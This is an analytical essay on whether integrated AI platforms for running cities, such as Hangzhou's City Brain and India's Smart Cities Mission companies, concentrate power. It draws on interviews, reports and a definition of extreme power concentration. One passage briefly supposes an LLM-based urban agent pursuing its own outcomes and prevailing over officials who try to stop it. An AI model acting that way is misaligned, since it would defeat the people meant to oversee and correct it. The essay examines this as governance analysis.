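# Do integrated AI platforms for running cities concentrate power?

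## What a city platform is and what the claim about power says

A city platform is a computer system that pools data from several of a city's services and uses artificial intelligence (AI) to inform or direct them. The services, or domains, are usually traffic, power, emergency response and the environment. Each normally has its own department, sensors and control room, and a platform connects them. In China, such a system is called a city brain. The best-known one, City Brain, began in Hangzhou in 2016 as a joint project of the city government and the technology company Alibaba. Lin and Wang report in *Urban management in authoritarian China* that nearly 500 Chinese cities had some form of smart-city technology by the early 2020s.

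Critics of these platforms argue that joining a city's systems puts them under the control of fewer people, and could even be a step towards a small group's permanent control over most people. Some parts of this claim are much easier to believe than others. Telling them apart requires knowing what a platform does and at which points a person can still refuse.

The idea goes back to IBM. In *A Smarter Planet*, a speech at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York on 6 November 2008, its chief executive, Sam Palmisano, proposed putting sensors and software into roads, grids and water systems. By January 2010 IBM had held nearly 100 conferences on smarter cities alone, Palmisano told a London audience in *Building a Smarter Planet* (2010). Fortune (2009) covered the one that New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, helped to open. Rio de Janeiro turned to IBM after the floods of April 2010, and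 its operations centre opened late that year. China's Communist Party took up the idea soon after IBM launched it and pushed it harder from 2014. Hangzhou followed in 2016, shortly before it hosted a G20 summit. The engineer Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud business, named and designed the city's platform, City Brain. *Future Cities Advisory Outlook 2025* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a UN-Habitat report on the subject, has Wang as its principal author and should be read with his role in mind. City Brain started with traffic jams. A 2018 version extended it across departments, and by April 2020 *Hangzhou City Brain makes life easier* (Hangzhou Municipal Government, 2020) listed 11 areas of use, including health care.

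### One ambulance call

At 10:55 on a September morning in 2022, Hangzhou's emergency dispatch hall received a call. A Mr Jiang had chest pain after exercise and was sweating heavily. Zhang, Pang and colleagues described the case in the Chinese newspaper *Health News* and gave the times of what followed. Their article is admiring, but it shows the layers of a platform in order.

The bottom layer is sensing. Dispatchers located Mr Jiang by GPS. The Zhejiang Provincial Government's *Emergency response in Hangzhou* (2024) describes how callers can also open a video link, so that a dispatcher can watch the patient and guide a bystander through chest compressions. Other data comes in all day, not just during emergencies. CNN (2019) reported that City Brain gathers video from intersection cameras and the GPS positions of cars and buses, which show road conditions.

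At first the readings and the people who can use them are in separate places. The emergency centre has the call, the traffic police have the signals, and the hospital has the heart specialists. Pooling means building a record that all of them can read. In Hangzhou, while an ambulance is still on the road, doctors at the receiving hospital can follow the patient's heart rate and blood oxygen, the ambulance's position and video from inside it. City staff told Lin and Wang that, despite Alibaba's role, most of the data in use came from government departments and affiliated bodies, such as hydropower companies.

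Software then uses the shared record to predict how long each route will take and when the ambulance will reach each junction. The arrival time matters because a light has to turn green early enough for the waiting cars to clear, but not so early that it holds up the cross street longer than necessary. Hangzhou's dispatch software also predicts how severe a case is from the caller's answers to a fixed series of questions.

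The next step is dispatch. In Mr Jiang's case a person, the head of the shift, sent the nearest ambulance. Actuation, the operation of physical equipment by software, followed two minutes later. A program called "one-key escort" planned the route, switched the traffic lights along it that allow remote control, and warned nearby drivers. The crew reached Mr Jiang's home at 11:05 and sent details of his condition to the hospital. By 11:12 the hospital's chest-pain team had made an initial diagnosis of a heart attack and started its emergency plan.

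Many traffic lights cannot be controlled remotely. According to *Learning to Help Emergency Vehicles Arrive Faster* (2022), Hefei, another large Chinese city, has 14,967 traffic cameras and over 3,000 major intersections. Its control centre can adjust the signals at only 1,338 of those intersections, so the city can monitor traffic much more widely than it can control it.

Designers of city brains often compare the layers to a nervous system. *City Brain, a New Architecture of Smart City* (2017) describes connected sensors as the sensory nerves, cloud computing as the central nervous system and networked industrial machinery as the motor nerves. Wang and colleagues instead use the saying "The greatest distance in the world is between traffic lights and traffic cameras," because the cameras collected data but had no connection to the lights that controlled traffic. The nervous system comparison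 is fair for the ambulance case, but a nervous system belongs to one body with one will, and a city government may not be unified in that way.

### Readings, records and commands in four domains

The same sequence can run in each domain, with different equipment at either end. The table gives typical examples of each stage.

| Domain | A reading | A shared record | A command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | A camera counts the cars waiting at a junction | Speeds and queues on the main roads, open to police and ambulance dispatchers | Keep this light green for longer |
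| Power | A meter records a building's use over 15 minutes | Demand by district, with a forecast of the evening peak | Raise a generator's output, or cut supply to a line |
| Emergency response | A phone gives the caller's location | The patient's condition and the ambulance's position, open to the hospital | Send this crew to this address |
| Environment | A gauge measures rainfall or fine particles in the air | A map of rain or pollution with warning levels | Sound a siren on a hillside, or close a valve in a water main |

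The evidence for the last column is uneven. Commands to traffic lights and ambulance crews are routine. For power, Palmisano's 2010 example involved only data collection. CenterPoint Energy, a Houston utility, had begun to collect its meter data every 15 minutes instead of once a month. Wang and colleagues mention platforms that forecast the load on the grid and help even out its peaks, and others that warn early of fine-particle pollution, but they describe these only briefly and don't say who can give orders to a power station or a factory. The valve in the table comes from research. *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (Han, Ning and colleagues, 2025) summarises work on a program that schedules valves and hydrants to keep contaminated water from spreading. A platform that covers all four domains may therefore control equipment in only one of them.

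### Four degrees of control

How much a platform does without human hands varies a great deal, and it helps to separate four degrees.

At the lowest level, the platform *displays* information. Rio's centre worked mainly this way in its early years. AS/COA's *Melding Technology and Urban Management* describes a control room that brought together about 30 municipal and state bodies, from the electricity provider to the fire department. The World Bank's *Watching Over Rio de Janeiro* (2013) describes 400 people working in shifts at screens that show footage from 900 cameras. The IBM software behind the room merged data from separate departments into dashboards and alerts, as two IBM employees explain in Lyle and Harrison (2014), *IBM Intelligent Operations Center*. The agencies still had to act on alerts themselves, but they no longer had to telephone one another first. Exceptions included alarms,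 reported by Hawaii Public Radio, that sounded in the hillside districts most exposed to flash floods.

A platform can also *recommend*. Hangzhou's ambulance doctors carry an app that suggests a hospital for a stroke patient, though they can choose another. For each hospital, the app adds the travel time and the usual wait there for clot-dissolving drugs, then suggests the one with the lowest total.

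At the next degree, the platform *dispatches staff*. When a patient is in critical condition and no nearby ambulance is free, Hangzhou's software can redirect one that is on its way to a milder case. If a crew has not set out within a minute of getting its order, the software phones them, and after three minutes it also alerts a manager. The people driving the ambulance could in principle refuse, but the order no longer needs a dispatcher, and the software quickly detects any delay.

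Finally, the platform *operates equipment*. The Hangzhou government says City Brain "commands traffic lights to turn green or red", and CNN reported that it coordinated more than 1,000 signals.

Published accounts do not always make clear which degree applies. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026) reports that an AI model in use at 360 intersections generates "optimal solutions", with staff at a control centre. The model might set the lights itself or advise the people who do. The degree also does not establish who made the decision, because software can change the lights after a person has decided that it should. In April 2025 a man in Zhengzhou called the traffic police because his wife was about to give birth, and officers at the command centre sent a night patrol to escort the car and used the signal system to clear a path (Zhengzhou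 Evening News, 2025). *Tech-savvy Hangzhou tries out new 'City Brain'* (Li, 2018), a China Daily advertorial, reports that a senior police officer watched the screen throughout a 2018 field test of City Brain's ambulance route.

Actuation also exists without pooling. Utah's transport department, UDOT, announced that Brigham City, a small town in the state, has fitted its ambulances and fire trucks with radio equipment that can turn a red light green. Han and colleagues trace adaptive signal systems, which adjust their timings to sensor readings, back to the rule-based software of the 1980s. Neither technology gives anyone authority over a second domain. Automation alone is therefore poor evidence that power has moved, and it is better to ask who can give orders through the automated system and to how many services.

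### Control and failure

People often use one name for two different worries about joined systems. A single point of control is one office or system from which someone can direct several domains. A single point of failure is one component whose breakdown stops several services. Palmisano raised both in his 2010 speech when he asked who held all the data and whether essential infrastructure would become only as secure and reliable as a laptop.

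A city can have a single point of failure without concentrated control, or the reverse. Suppose traffic lights and ambulance dispatch both depend on one data centre. A fire there would stop both, although the technicians who run it have no authority over either service. Or suppose a mayor's office can give orders to the police, the power company and the ambulance service, each of which has its own computers. If the office lost its connection, the services would keep running, but the mayor would still hold a great deal of control. A backup data centre would help in the event of a fire, but it wouldn't reduce the mayor's control. The two problems overlap when somebody can cause a breakdown on purpose, because threatening to stop a service is a form of power.

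### What "extreme power concentration" means

Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs, who write on AI governance, define power in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026) as an actor's ability "to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others", adapting the sociologist Max Weber. Their definition of extreme power concentration is exact enough to test and has three conditions. First, AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, whether economic, political, military or over what people know and believe. Second, that actor or group must use the power to severely disempower a majority of people. Third, the result must become structurally entrenched, so that it sustains itself and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

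Stead and Hobbs deliberately reserve "extreme" for something worse and more lasting than repressive governments and severe inequality, which they accept already disempower great numbers of people. The majority in their definition is a majority of the world's population. One office could therefore take complete control of a city of ten million without meeting the definition, and even the capture of a country might be only part of what it describes.

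### The five steps of the claim

To get from a traffic control room to that outcome, five things have to be true.

1. *Authority over several domains moves to one office.* Shared data is not enough. The office has to be able to give orders that the separate departments used to give.
2. *That office needs fewer people's consent.* A veto point is a person or office whose refusal can stop an action. If a police engineer has to approve each change to the lights, the engineer is a veto point. If software carries out the office's order directly, that veto point has gone.
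3. *The office can use one service to exert pressure in another.* This is leverage, the ability to make someone comply by giving or withholding something they need. An office that could cut a shop's electricity because its owner had joined a protest would have it.
4. *Others cannot undo the arrangement.* Voters, courts, councils or superiors can no longer remove the people in charge, and the city cannot limit, replace or switch off the platform. This is entrenchment at the scale of a city.
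5. *Control of cities adds up to control of a country.*

Several of the mechanisms Stead and Hobbs describe match these steps, though they do not write about city platforms. They point out that rulers have always needed a coalition of generals and senior officials who could turn against them, and that loyal AI systems might do the coalition's work. A city office that needs fewer people's consent is a small version of that. They also describe how an actor who controls indispensable AI infrastructure could dictate terms to those who depend on it, which is leverage. Among the ways power becomes entrenched, they list dependence on AI systems with no remaining alternative. They explain much less about how control over many separate cities would become one actor's control over a country, so that part of the claim needs support from other sources.

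Officials are the obvious candidates to gain power from a city platform, since in China the mayor or the party secretary usually heads the group that sets up a city brain. Suppliers could also gain power, because cities contract out much of the programming and maintenance, and a city may become unable to afford to replace the company that supplies its platform. This supplier dependence could give a firm a say in matters that no one elected or appointed it to decide.

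The remaining candidate is the AI itself. Stead and Hobbs's definition excludes it because they treat AI as a means by which people acquire power. An ordinary signal-timing program gives little reason to include it, because engineers set the program's goal and can change it. The case is less simple for the agents that Han and colleagues survey, which run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Their outputs range from written reports to control commands, such as switching a traffic signal. Such a system would hold power in Stead and Hobbs's sense only if it pursued outcomes of its own and could bring them about even when officials tried to stop it. It would not meet that test just because officials had long approved its output without looking, although that habit would make the test easier to meet later.

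The full claim needs all five steps, so it cannot be more probable than the least likely of them. If each step had a four-in-five chance of holding given the earlier ones, the full claim would have about a one-in-three chance. Those figures are only an illustration, but they show why good evidence for the early steps does not carry over to the last. The early steps still matter in their own right, because a mayor who used the electricity supply against an opponent would do real harm even if the national government dismissed him a year later.

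The first four steps could also hold in many places while the fifth fails. Fifty rival mayors could each have an entrenched office and a separate city platform, and nobody would control the country. To control it, one actor would have to command the mayors or hold something that all fifty platforms need, and also prevail over an army, a treasury and national courts that no city platform operates.

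## The case for joining a city's systems

Supporters of city platforms mainly argue that the platforms reduce waste. Wang Jian, who designed City Brain, asks whether a city could keep developing with 10% of the resources it uses today. In the 2025 UN-Habitat report on AI and cities, Wang and colleagues give the fullest version of his argument, which is that pooled data lets a city do more with the land, energy and road space it already has.

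UN-Habitat published the report with a disclaimer that the report does not necessarily reflect the agency's views. The Vanke Foundation and Xinchao Media, a Chinese advertising group, funded it. The foundation's chairman also chairs the UN-Habitat council that issued the report, and Xinchao's co-chairman is the council's vice chair. One of Wang's co-authors directs a research office at Alibaba Cloud, which sells City Brain, and two others work at a City Brain research institute in Hangzhou. Many of the case studies came from the agencies and companies whose projects they describe.

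### The argument from waste

The 10% figure comes from Hangzhou, where City Brain's sensors showed that only about 300,000 of the city's roughly 3 million registered vehicles were on the road at peak times. Wang and colleagues give almost the same ratio for a second, unnamed city. Chinese cities had been fighting congestion by limiting registrations or banning some number plates on certain days. Those policies target the cars that people own, but traffic consists of a much smaller number that changes by the minute. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about water. In Ireland, up to a quarter of the supply leaks from the pipes, far more than households could save by using less.

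In an earlier article, which HackerNoon excerpted, Wang argued that data would come to matter more than land in the development of cities, because finding and using spare capacity has the same effect as building more. The case for joining systems is that some problems are too broad for any single department to see in full or fix alone. Planners, road builders, traffic police and drivers, for example, all contribute to a traffic jam. Wang therefore compares the city to a living organism, which needs a brain so that its parts act together.

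The paper's finding that 90% of cars are idle doesn't show that the roads have room, because a car parked at home takes up a parking space and no road. The paper's satellite images are better evidence. They show 106,808 vehicles inside Beijing's second ring road, 40,784 of them on the road, and a good deal of underused road space, even though drivers there complain of severe congestion. Empty space on one street is useful only if somebody can steer drivers to it from another, which signal control and route guidance are meant to do.

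Nothing in the report comes close to a tenfold saving in land, energy or water. The improvements on that scale are in waiting times, such as hotel check-in, which fell from five minutes to 30 seconds.

### From cameras to traffic lights

The technical paper *City brain* (2019) describes a sequence of recognising what is in a video, prediction and then intervention. Hangzhou already had thousands of cameras when the project began, but nobody could watch all the footage. Min Wanli of Alibaba Cloud said that doing so would take about 150,000 police officers working around the clock, according to *Free Flowing* (Li, 2019), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review. The project uses image recognition instead. Alibaba Cloud's product page, *City Brain*, claims that the software analyses video from more than 3,000 cameras as it arrives and has raised the share of footage in use from 11% to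 100%.

A camera records every vehicle at one spot but not the road beyond it. Location data can show how fast traffic is moving between junctions, based on how long a phone or a bus takes to get from one to the next. City Brain uses data from AutoNavi, Alibaba's navigation service, along with traffic police posts on the social network Weibo. Together these sources show where a queue is, how fast it is growing and often what caused it, such as a crash.

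The software can then choose signal timings. A traffic engineer mainly adjusts three things: how long a junction takes to run through all its lights, how much of that time each direction gets, and how long after one junction's green the next junction's green begins. The third setting can produce a "green wave", in which a group of cars meets one green light after another. If two junctions are 500 metres apart and traffic moves at 50 km/h, the second light should turn green 36 seconds after the first. The right settings change with the traffic, so a fixed timetable performs badly on an unusual day.

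At Hangzhou's expressway entrances, City Brain checks its results and resets the lights every two minutes. Holding cars briefly on a slip road can keep an expressway moving, because too many cars joining at once slow everybody down. By late 2019 City Brain controlled half of the lights at these entrances, and Li reports that traffic there flowed 15.3% more freely. ITU's *Beijing's autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People's Republic of)*, a case summary from the UN's telecommunications agency, describes a system in Beijing's Tongzhou district that changes its method during the day. When traffic is light, each junction adapts on its own. As traffic builds, the lights along stretches of road turn green in sequence, and at the peak the software coordinates a whole area and diverts some traffic around its edge.

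An ambulance gets a cleared route, as Mr Jiang's did. Before it leaves, the software compares several routes using the current speed and number of vehicles on each road. Li's 2018 article for China Daily describes a field test in Hangzhou's Xiaoshan district, where an ambulance travelled seven kilometres through 21 traffic lights in about 14 minutes. The trip normally took nearly half an hour. The ambulance averaged only about 30 km/h, so most of the gain must have come from not stopping. The saving works out at roughly 45 seconds per light, which is believable for a busy road.

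Ambulance routing is a better argument for joining systems than the green wave, because it requires the emergency service and the police to work together. The green wave relies on cameras and signals that both belong to traffic management, so a city can connect them without involving any other department.

### A shared parking system

Parking also crosses a boundary, because many owners run a city's car parks. Hangzhou's old records listed about 740,000 spaces. When the city connected 6,300 car parks to one platform, it found 1.82 million. If a car park beside a hospital or a school is full, the platform looks for another within 300 metres that has more than a tenth of its spaces free. Registered drivers can pay after leaving, which has cut the time at the exit from 30 seconds to under two.

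Wang and colleagues report that the average parking space now serves 1.85 cars a day instead of 1.6, a 16% rise they consider equivalent to adding 250,000 spaces. They also report a total saving of over 3 million hours at the exits. Both figures pass a rough check. A 16% gain on 1.82 million spaces is a little more than 250,000, and 28 seconds saved on each of 380 million payments is almost 3 million hours. But elsewhere in the report they give the improvement in turnover as 40%, without explaining the difference.

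It is also unclear whether the platform caused the rise. The number of vehicles in Hangzhou grew from about 3 million in 2019 to 4.8 million in 2024. With more drivers looking for parking, each space would probably have served more cars a day even without a platform. The discovery of a million unrecorded spaces is stronger evidence for pooling, since the owner of a single car park could not have found them.

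### What the traffic claims are worth

Most accounts of City Brain's success rely on a few figures, nearly all of which came from the organisations that built or ran the system.

| Claim | Place | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds 15% higher, 3 minutes saved per trip | Xiaoshan district | Alibaba Cloud |
| Emergency response times halved, 7 minutes saved | Xiaoshan district | Alibaba Cloud; a similar claim from the police trials in Li (2018) |
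| Incident identification more than 92% accurate | Downtown Hangzhou | Alibaba Cloud |
| Fall from 5th to 57th among China's most congested cities | Hangzhou | CNN and Li (2019), neither naming who compiled the ranking |

The figures in the first claim are consistent with each other. A car that goes 15% faster takes about 13% less time, so if it saves three minutes, the trip used to take about 23 minutes. That is a normal length for a drive across a large city, although the whole drive would have to be on roads with automated signals. Alibaba Cloud doesn't say which roads or hours it measured, or for how long.

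Alibaba's and China Daily's figures for emergency response don't match. Alibaba says response times fell by 50%, or seven minutes, which means they dropped from 14 minutes to seven. China Daily reported that emergency vehicles became 50% more efficient and saved seven minutes per trip. If "efficient" means fast, trips took a third less time, falling from 21 minutes to 14. Xiaoshan's traffic police had by then run more than 60 field tests, and it is unclear how much the average reflects those tests rather than real emergencies, which senior officers don't watch on screen.

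Alibaba's 92% figure could mean several things. If 100 accidents happen in a day and the software raises 50 alarms, of which 46 are real, its alarms are 92% accurate but it has missed 54 accidents. Control room staff need to know both the share of alarms that are real and the share of accidents detected, but Alibaba gives only one figure.

The ranking is the most quoted claim and the hardest to interpret. Li's Beijing Review article dates Hangzhou's fall to the years from 2016 to 2018 and credits it largely to City Brain, while CNN attributes that explanation to Alibaba. The China Daily article instead reports that Hangzhou went from the top three in 2015 to 48th within a year of the pilot's launch. A city can fall in such a ranking because traffic gets worse in other cities or because it opens a metro line. Hangzhou also started the project when its traffic was unusually bad, and unusually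 bad years tend to be followed by more ordinary ones regardless.

Later figures make the ranking even harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues report that the number of cars in Hangzhou grew by 65% over nearly a decade while its congestion index stayed "largely unchanged". If so, either other cities got worse or an early improvement later disappeared. Wang and colleagues treat the result as a success because so many more people now own cars. But their main finding is that car ownership is a poor guide to how many cars are on the road, so we can't use the 65% growth to estimate how bad traffic would have been without City Brain.

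They also credit the system with improving traffic flow by about 15% in pilot zones, citing CNN. But the only 15% in CNN's article is a McKinsey Global Institute forecast that cities using such systems would cut commutes by 15% to 20% by 2025. Their figure may have come from Alibaba's claim about Xiaoshan.

Two different releases are called City Brain 3.0, and all the results in the table are older than both. Hangzhou Municipal Government's *Intelligent platform helps Chinese cities go digital* (2020) covers the launch of the first, a product that Alibaba Cloud announced in June 2020 for use in many cities. In 2025, Hangzhou released its own City Brain 3.0, which uses large language models.

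### The missing comparison

Nanchang, the capital of Jiangxi province, is proponents' favourite example outside Hangzhou. It introduced a city brain in 2020 and that December lifted the number-plate driving restrictions it had imposed for 11 years. Wang and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2022 average speeds rose from 31.9 to 38.0 km/h and the congestion index fell from 1.31 to 1.27, although residents owned 26.5% more vehicles.

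These two results are hard to reconcile. A congestion index is usually the time a trip takes divided by the time it would take on an empty road. If speeds had risen by 19% on the same roads, the index should have fallen to about 1.10. Perhaps the two figures cover different roads, or the roads became faster even when empty. Covid restrictions also kept many people in China at home during 2022. A comparison with a similar city without a city brain would have helped to separate these causes, but the paper doesn't include one.

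Other cities report gains of about the same size. Shanghai's police told a press conference in January 2026 that average speeds had risen by 12.9% at the 360 intersections using their AI model, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government. For Tongzhou, ITU reports a 15.6% increase in speed and a 32.5% cut in travel time. That increase in speed would cut travel time on the same trips by only 13.5%, so the 32.5% figure must describe something else.

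The largest academic estimate comes from *Big-data empowered traffic signal control could reduce urban carbon emission* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2025), which covered China's 100 most congested cities. It found that adaptive signals cut trip times by 11% at peak hours and 8% at other times. These figures came from simulations, as Critchley notes in *How Big Data Could Reduce Traffic Carbon Emissions* (2025). Unlike a before-and-after comparison, a simulation can hold everything else constant, but it only shows what should happen if drivers and equipment behave as the model assumes. Two of the researchers, Jie Fang and Kan Wu, also co-wrote the UN-Habitat report.

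Economists compared 187 Chinese cities from 2008 to 2017 and found that congestion fell and public transport improved in those that adopted smart-city programmes. This is better evidence than any single city's success story. But smart-city programmes are broader than integrated platforms and can include new buses as well as new software, and the study period ended just as City Brain was starting.

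No published evaluation of City Brain seems to use comparison roads or cities. *Optimizing Urban Mobility in Hangzhou* (Hanxiang and Wai Yie, 2025) found better traffic flow in pilot corridors and much shorter emergency response times, but its summary of the results mentions no roads without the system. A proper test would be cheap, and the city would learn more from a few months of it than from ten years of rankings. The city could turn the software's control of the lights on or off at random each week and compare travel times.

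Until someone does this, a cut in travel time of roughly a tenth is a reasonable guess for roads where the traffic lights previously ran on fixed timings. The simulation, Shanghai's police and Alibaba's Xiaoshan figure all give savings of 11% to 13%, though each result came from people with some reason to hope for a good one. Even a firm estimate would mainly show the value of connecting cameras to traffic lights, and would not show that a city gains by putting its traffic, power and emergency services on one platform.

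### The proponents' answer on power

Wang and colleagues say that City Brain is moving Hangzhou from a government-led model towards "collaborative governance", in which businesses and residents take part alongside the government. They want community groups, schools and small businesses to shape each use of the platform "rather than a single authority". They also call for audits of important algorithms, continued human involvement in decisions informed by AI, and laws that establish who owns the data and who is accountable for the decisions. They cite Hangzhou's 2020 ordinance on City Brain as an example of what such a law can do, though under the ordinance the city government leads and coordinates the work.

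CNN cited a survey by the technology company Tencent and the state broadcaster CCTV in which nearly 80% of respondents worried about AI's effect on their privacy. Wang told CNN that "we have to solve the privacy issue", but he expected the benefits to outweigh the concerns because cities would use fewer natural resources.

Proponents are more persuasive when they describe how a divided administration treats people. During the pandemic in 2020, Chinese governments offered emergency money to small businesses, but many owners missed it because they did not hear of it in time. Those who applied the old way had to collect seven documents and take them to one department after another, a process that could last more than a month. Hangzhou built a service called Qinqing Online that checked government records to find eligible firms and paid them without an official's approval. In one week it made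 149,000 payments worth 10.9 billion yuan.

Number-plate bans are another example. A city that can't tell which roads are full may keep a fifth of its drivers off the roads as a precaution, including many who would have caused no delay. If better information lets the city lift the ban, as Nanchang did, residents regain the freedom to drive when they choose. The paper describes this as a move from control to empowerment.

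Their argument is also about power, although they seldom put it that way. When five offices must each approve a payment, each of them can delay it, lose the file or expect a favour. Automatic payment removes those opportunities, so a shop owner who qualifies no longer depends on a clerk's goodwill. The owner still depends on whoever writes the eligibility rules and controls the records used to apply them. Wang and colleagues recommend transparency and audits at that level, but they pay much more attention to the delays that joining departments would remove than to the chances to refuse that departments would lose.

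## The case that joining them concentrates power

Critics of city platforms argue that an official who can delay a payment can also delay an improper order. If five departments have to act before something happens, each of them can ask what the order is for. A platform that lets one office act for all five removes the delays, but it also removes the departments' chance to question the order.

Critics disagree about whether officials, suppliers or the AI itself would gain power. The argument that officials would gain it draws on interviews and government documents, while the other two rely much more on reasoning about what a supplier or the AI could do.

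### Who gives the orders in Hangzhou

In a chapter of Wen-Hsuan Tsai's *Reshaping the State*, a 2026 book on Chinese political institutions, Lin and Wang describe in detail who runs City Brain. They interviewed ten local officials and three scholars at official institutions between June 2020 and May 2022. Many interviewees were reluctant to discuss social control, though some said more once they trusted the interviewers.

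The researchers trace the platform to problems with enforcement and coordination that long predate AI. Until the 1990s, Chinese cities enforced rules largely through workplaces and household registration, which tied each family to one place. Market reforms then broke up the old workplaces and brought migrants into the cities. City departments also became more independent and began to work against one another. For example, an agriculture bureau that wanted more lean meat might encourage pig farmers to use the drug clenbuterol, which broke another bureau's rules.

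The party responded by merging enforcement. In 2002 the State Council, China's cabinet, chose Chongqing and Guangdong for pilot projects, and in 2005 the Beijing district of Dongcheng combined several departments into one urban management committee. In December 2015 party leaders proposed digital platforms with five functions, including command and supervision. City Brain began the following year. Efforts to centralise therefore began before City Brain, and China would probably have pursued them without AI.

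A city brain has a leading group at the top, a committee that directs work across departments. The party secretary or the mayor chairs it, and its members are usually the heads of the city's departments and districts. A data bureau does the daily work. It has the same rank as other bureaus, but the mayor usually manages it, which gives its requests more weight.

In Hangzhou, the data bureau collects records from 101 departments and localities. How much each one uploads counts in its officials' annual appraisals. If a department uploads too little, the mayor severely criticises its head, who becomes less likely to be promoted. The bureau combines the records in a shared database, City Brain analyses them, and the results go back to the departments.

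Special teams help the departments act on the results together. Each team has members from several departments and one lead agency. For example, the police lead the traffic team, which the city set up in April 2016. That team also includes transport and health officials.

A party secretary could give orders to department heads long before City Brain existed, so this chain adds little formal authority. It mainly makes quiet resistance harder. Suppose a mayor orders the environment bureau to inspect every factory on a river within a week. The bureau might reply that it has too few inspectors, or that it has already finished. The mayor has to take its word if only the bureau holds the records, but can check if they are in a shared database. The mayor still needs the bureau to carry out the order, but the bureau has lost its easiest way to avoid it. This is good evidence that people at the top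 need less consent from those below them.

The special teams could also shift power between departments. When the police lead a team, they gain influence over transport and health staff who do not normally work for them. Lin and Wang describe this as coordination and don't report whether a transport official could refuse a request.

The chain also has weaknesses. Departments appraised on how much data they upload have no reason to include their most revealing records. The researchers themselves report that poor communication between departments hampered Zhengzhou's response to the 2021 floods.

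### What the platform is for

Lin and Wang conclude that the main purpose of Chinese smart cities is "comprehensive law enforcement". The phrase means getting all departments to enforce national rules and directives together, so it covers public utilities and building work as well as public order. They argue that in practice Hangzhou's officials use the platform mostly for disease control and policing, because their appraisals treat social stability as a "hard target". Officials whose promotion depends on preventing protests have a reason to use the platform's information for that purpose.

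Lin and Wang draw part of their evidence from how Hangzhou organised its special teams. Disease control and traffic policing each had a team, while schools, jobs, welfare and utilities had to share one. But elsewhere in the chapter they list separate teams for health care, tourism and environmental protection, which suggests that the city's priorities were broader.

Lin and Wang also describe how City Brain monitors the electricity use of more than 350 elderly people who live alone. If someone's use drops sharply, the system alerts a social worker, who visits to check on them. They suggest that even here officials may be thinking of public order, because a death through neglect could lead to street protests. That may be true of some officials. But if a welfare visit to a pensioner counts as evidence for the theory, it is hard to imagine a use of the platform that would count against it.

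The researchers accept that the party had other motives, and they don't claim that their findings apply outside Hangzhou, which is richer than most Chinese cities. They also note that China created a national data agency in 2023, whose effect on city platforms was still uncertain when they wrote. Their interviews took place while China was trying to stamp out every outbreak of Covid, so disease control may have mattered more to officials then than it does now. At least one of their figures looks wrong. They report that Hangzhou needed 150,000 traffic police on duty each day before City Brain, which is probably a garbled version of Min Wanli's estimate of how many officers it would take to watch the city's cameras.

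Their account of the chain of command is better supported than their account of its purpose, and it matters more for the question of power. A mayor with a leading group, a shared database and joint teams can use them to clear a traffic jam or break up a protest, whatever their designers intended.

### Cities with elected councils

Hangzhou's leaders were powerful before they had a platform. India is a better place to look for a change, because its cities have elected councils that could lose power. In 2015 the national government launched the Smart Cities Mission, a programme to modernise 100 cities. The Mission let cities decide what "smart" meant (Centre for Policy Research, 2022), but it required each one to set up a company, known as a special purpose vehicle, to choose, fund and run the projects.

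The national guidelines, which the Amaravati Smart and Sustainable City Corporation's *Special Purpose Vehicle (SPV)* reproduces, give the city and the state government equal shares in each company. The state government decides which appointed official chairs it, and a ministry in Delhi must approve the chief executive's appointment and removal. The guidelines also encourage the city to give the company the council's "rights and obligations" for the project, and to give the chief executive the city's decision-making powers. A project that once needed the council's approval then needs only the board's, so the council loses its veto even if the company uses no software.

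Scroll reported that the parties running several city corporations in Maharashtra opposed the Mission, and that much of the opposition came from a fear that the companies would sideline elected bodies. The state's chief minister eventually won the corporations' approval.

Marie Hélène Zérah, a researcher at France's National Research Institute for Sustainable Development, later interviewed people who ran the companies. In an article republished by the Centre for Financial Accountability, she reports that they always praised the arrangement with the same words, "there is no political interference". Most local politicians had no seat on the board, and those who did had little say. The national government used the programme to promote its own idea of a city, which included command centres that pool data from urban services. State governments could see what each city was doing and block projects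 that did not fit their priorities.

Marsden, Reardon and colleagues (2024), in *Tightly Bound, Loosely Interpreted*, interviewed 15 to 20 people in each of four cities and found that the results varied widely. In Indore, the national, state and city governments were politically aligned. The company's chief executive was also a senior official of the city administration, and the researchers found it hard to identify anyone who could stop what the state wanted. One interviewee described the company as "a helping hand to the commissioner", the state-appointed official who runs the city.

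Kochi was different because its elected mayor and the state government were at odds. State officials dominated the company's board. They didn't circulate papers early enough for the council to discuss them, and they left disputes out of the record. The council lost its say over the company, but it could still obstruct the company's plans because many projects needed land that local bodies could refuse to provide. The company dropped some of its original plans and turned to easier projects, such as Wi-Fi masts.

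In Jaipur, the company worked mainly inside the historic walled city and struggled to build even a car park beyond it. In Bengaluru, the city administration absorbed the company by making the city's commissioner its chief executive. All four companies followed the same national rules, so those alone can't explain why one met almost no opposition and another stalled. Existing relations between the city and the state mattered at least as much. Marsden and colleagues still conclude that the companies weakened elected city governments overall.

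*Smart Cities Mission* (2024), a report by the Indian parliament's Standing Committee on Housing and Urban Affairs, records that members asked the ministry about concerns that the companies were diluting the power of local bodies. The ministry replied that the companies complemented those bodies and allowed quicker decisions. Each city was supposed to have an advisory forum where members of parliament, the mayor and residents could comment on projects. By September 2023 the 100 cities had held 778 forum meetings, an average of fewer than eight each over at least five years. Amaravati and Imphal had held none. A forum that meets about once a year is unlikely to stop a project. Even the World Economic Forum (2023), which takes a favourable view of the Mission, says that elected representatives were more involved in some cities than in others.

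Other evidence suggests that the companies were not very powerful. The ministry's most senior official told the committee that some of them existed mostly on paper and passed their projects to other organisations. In some of the slowest cities, the state moved the chief executive to another job every six months or sooner, which left little time to build up power. Zérah adds that some mayors and long-serving councillors did influence projects. In her view, the Mission further weakened local democracy, but it was already weak long before 2015, and some cities had failed to hold regular elections.

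She also expected most states to dissolve the companies once the programme ended. But the ministry has advised keeping them and giving them new work, according to Construction World's *MoHUA Plans New Role for Smart City SPVs*. The parliamentary committee had also recommended using the companies' expertise in future projects, as PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* notes. An arrangement that bypassed councils for a five-year programme could therefore become permanent.

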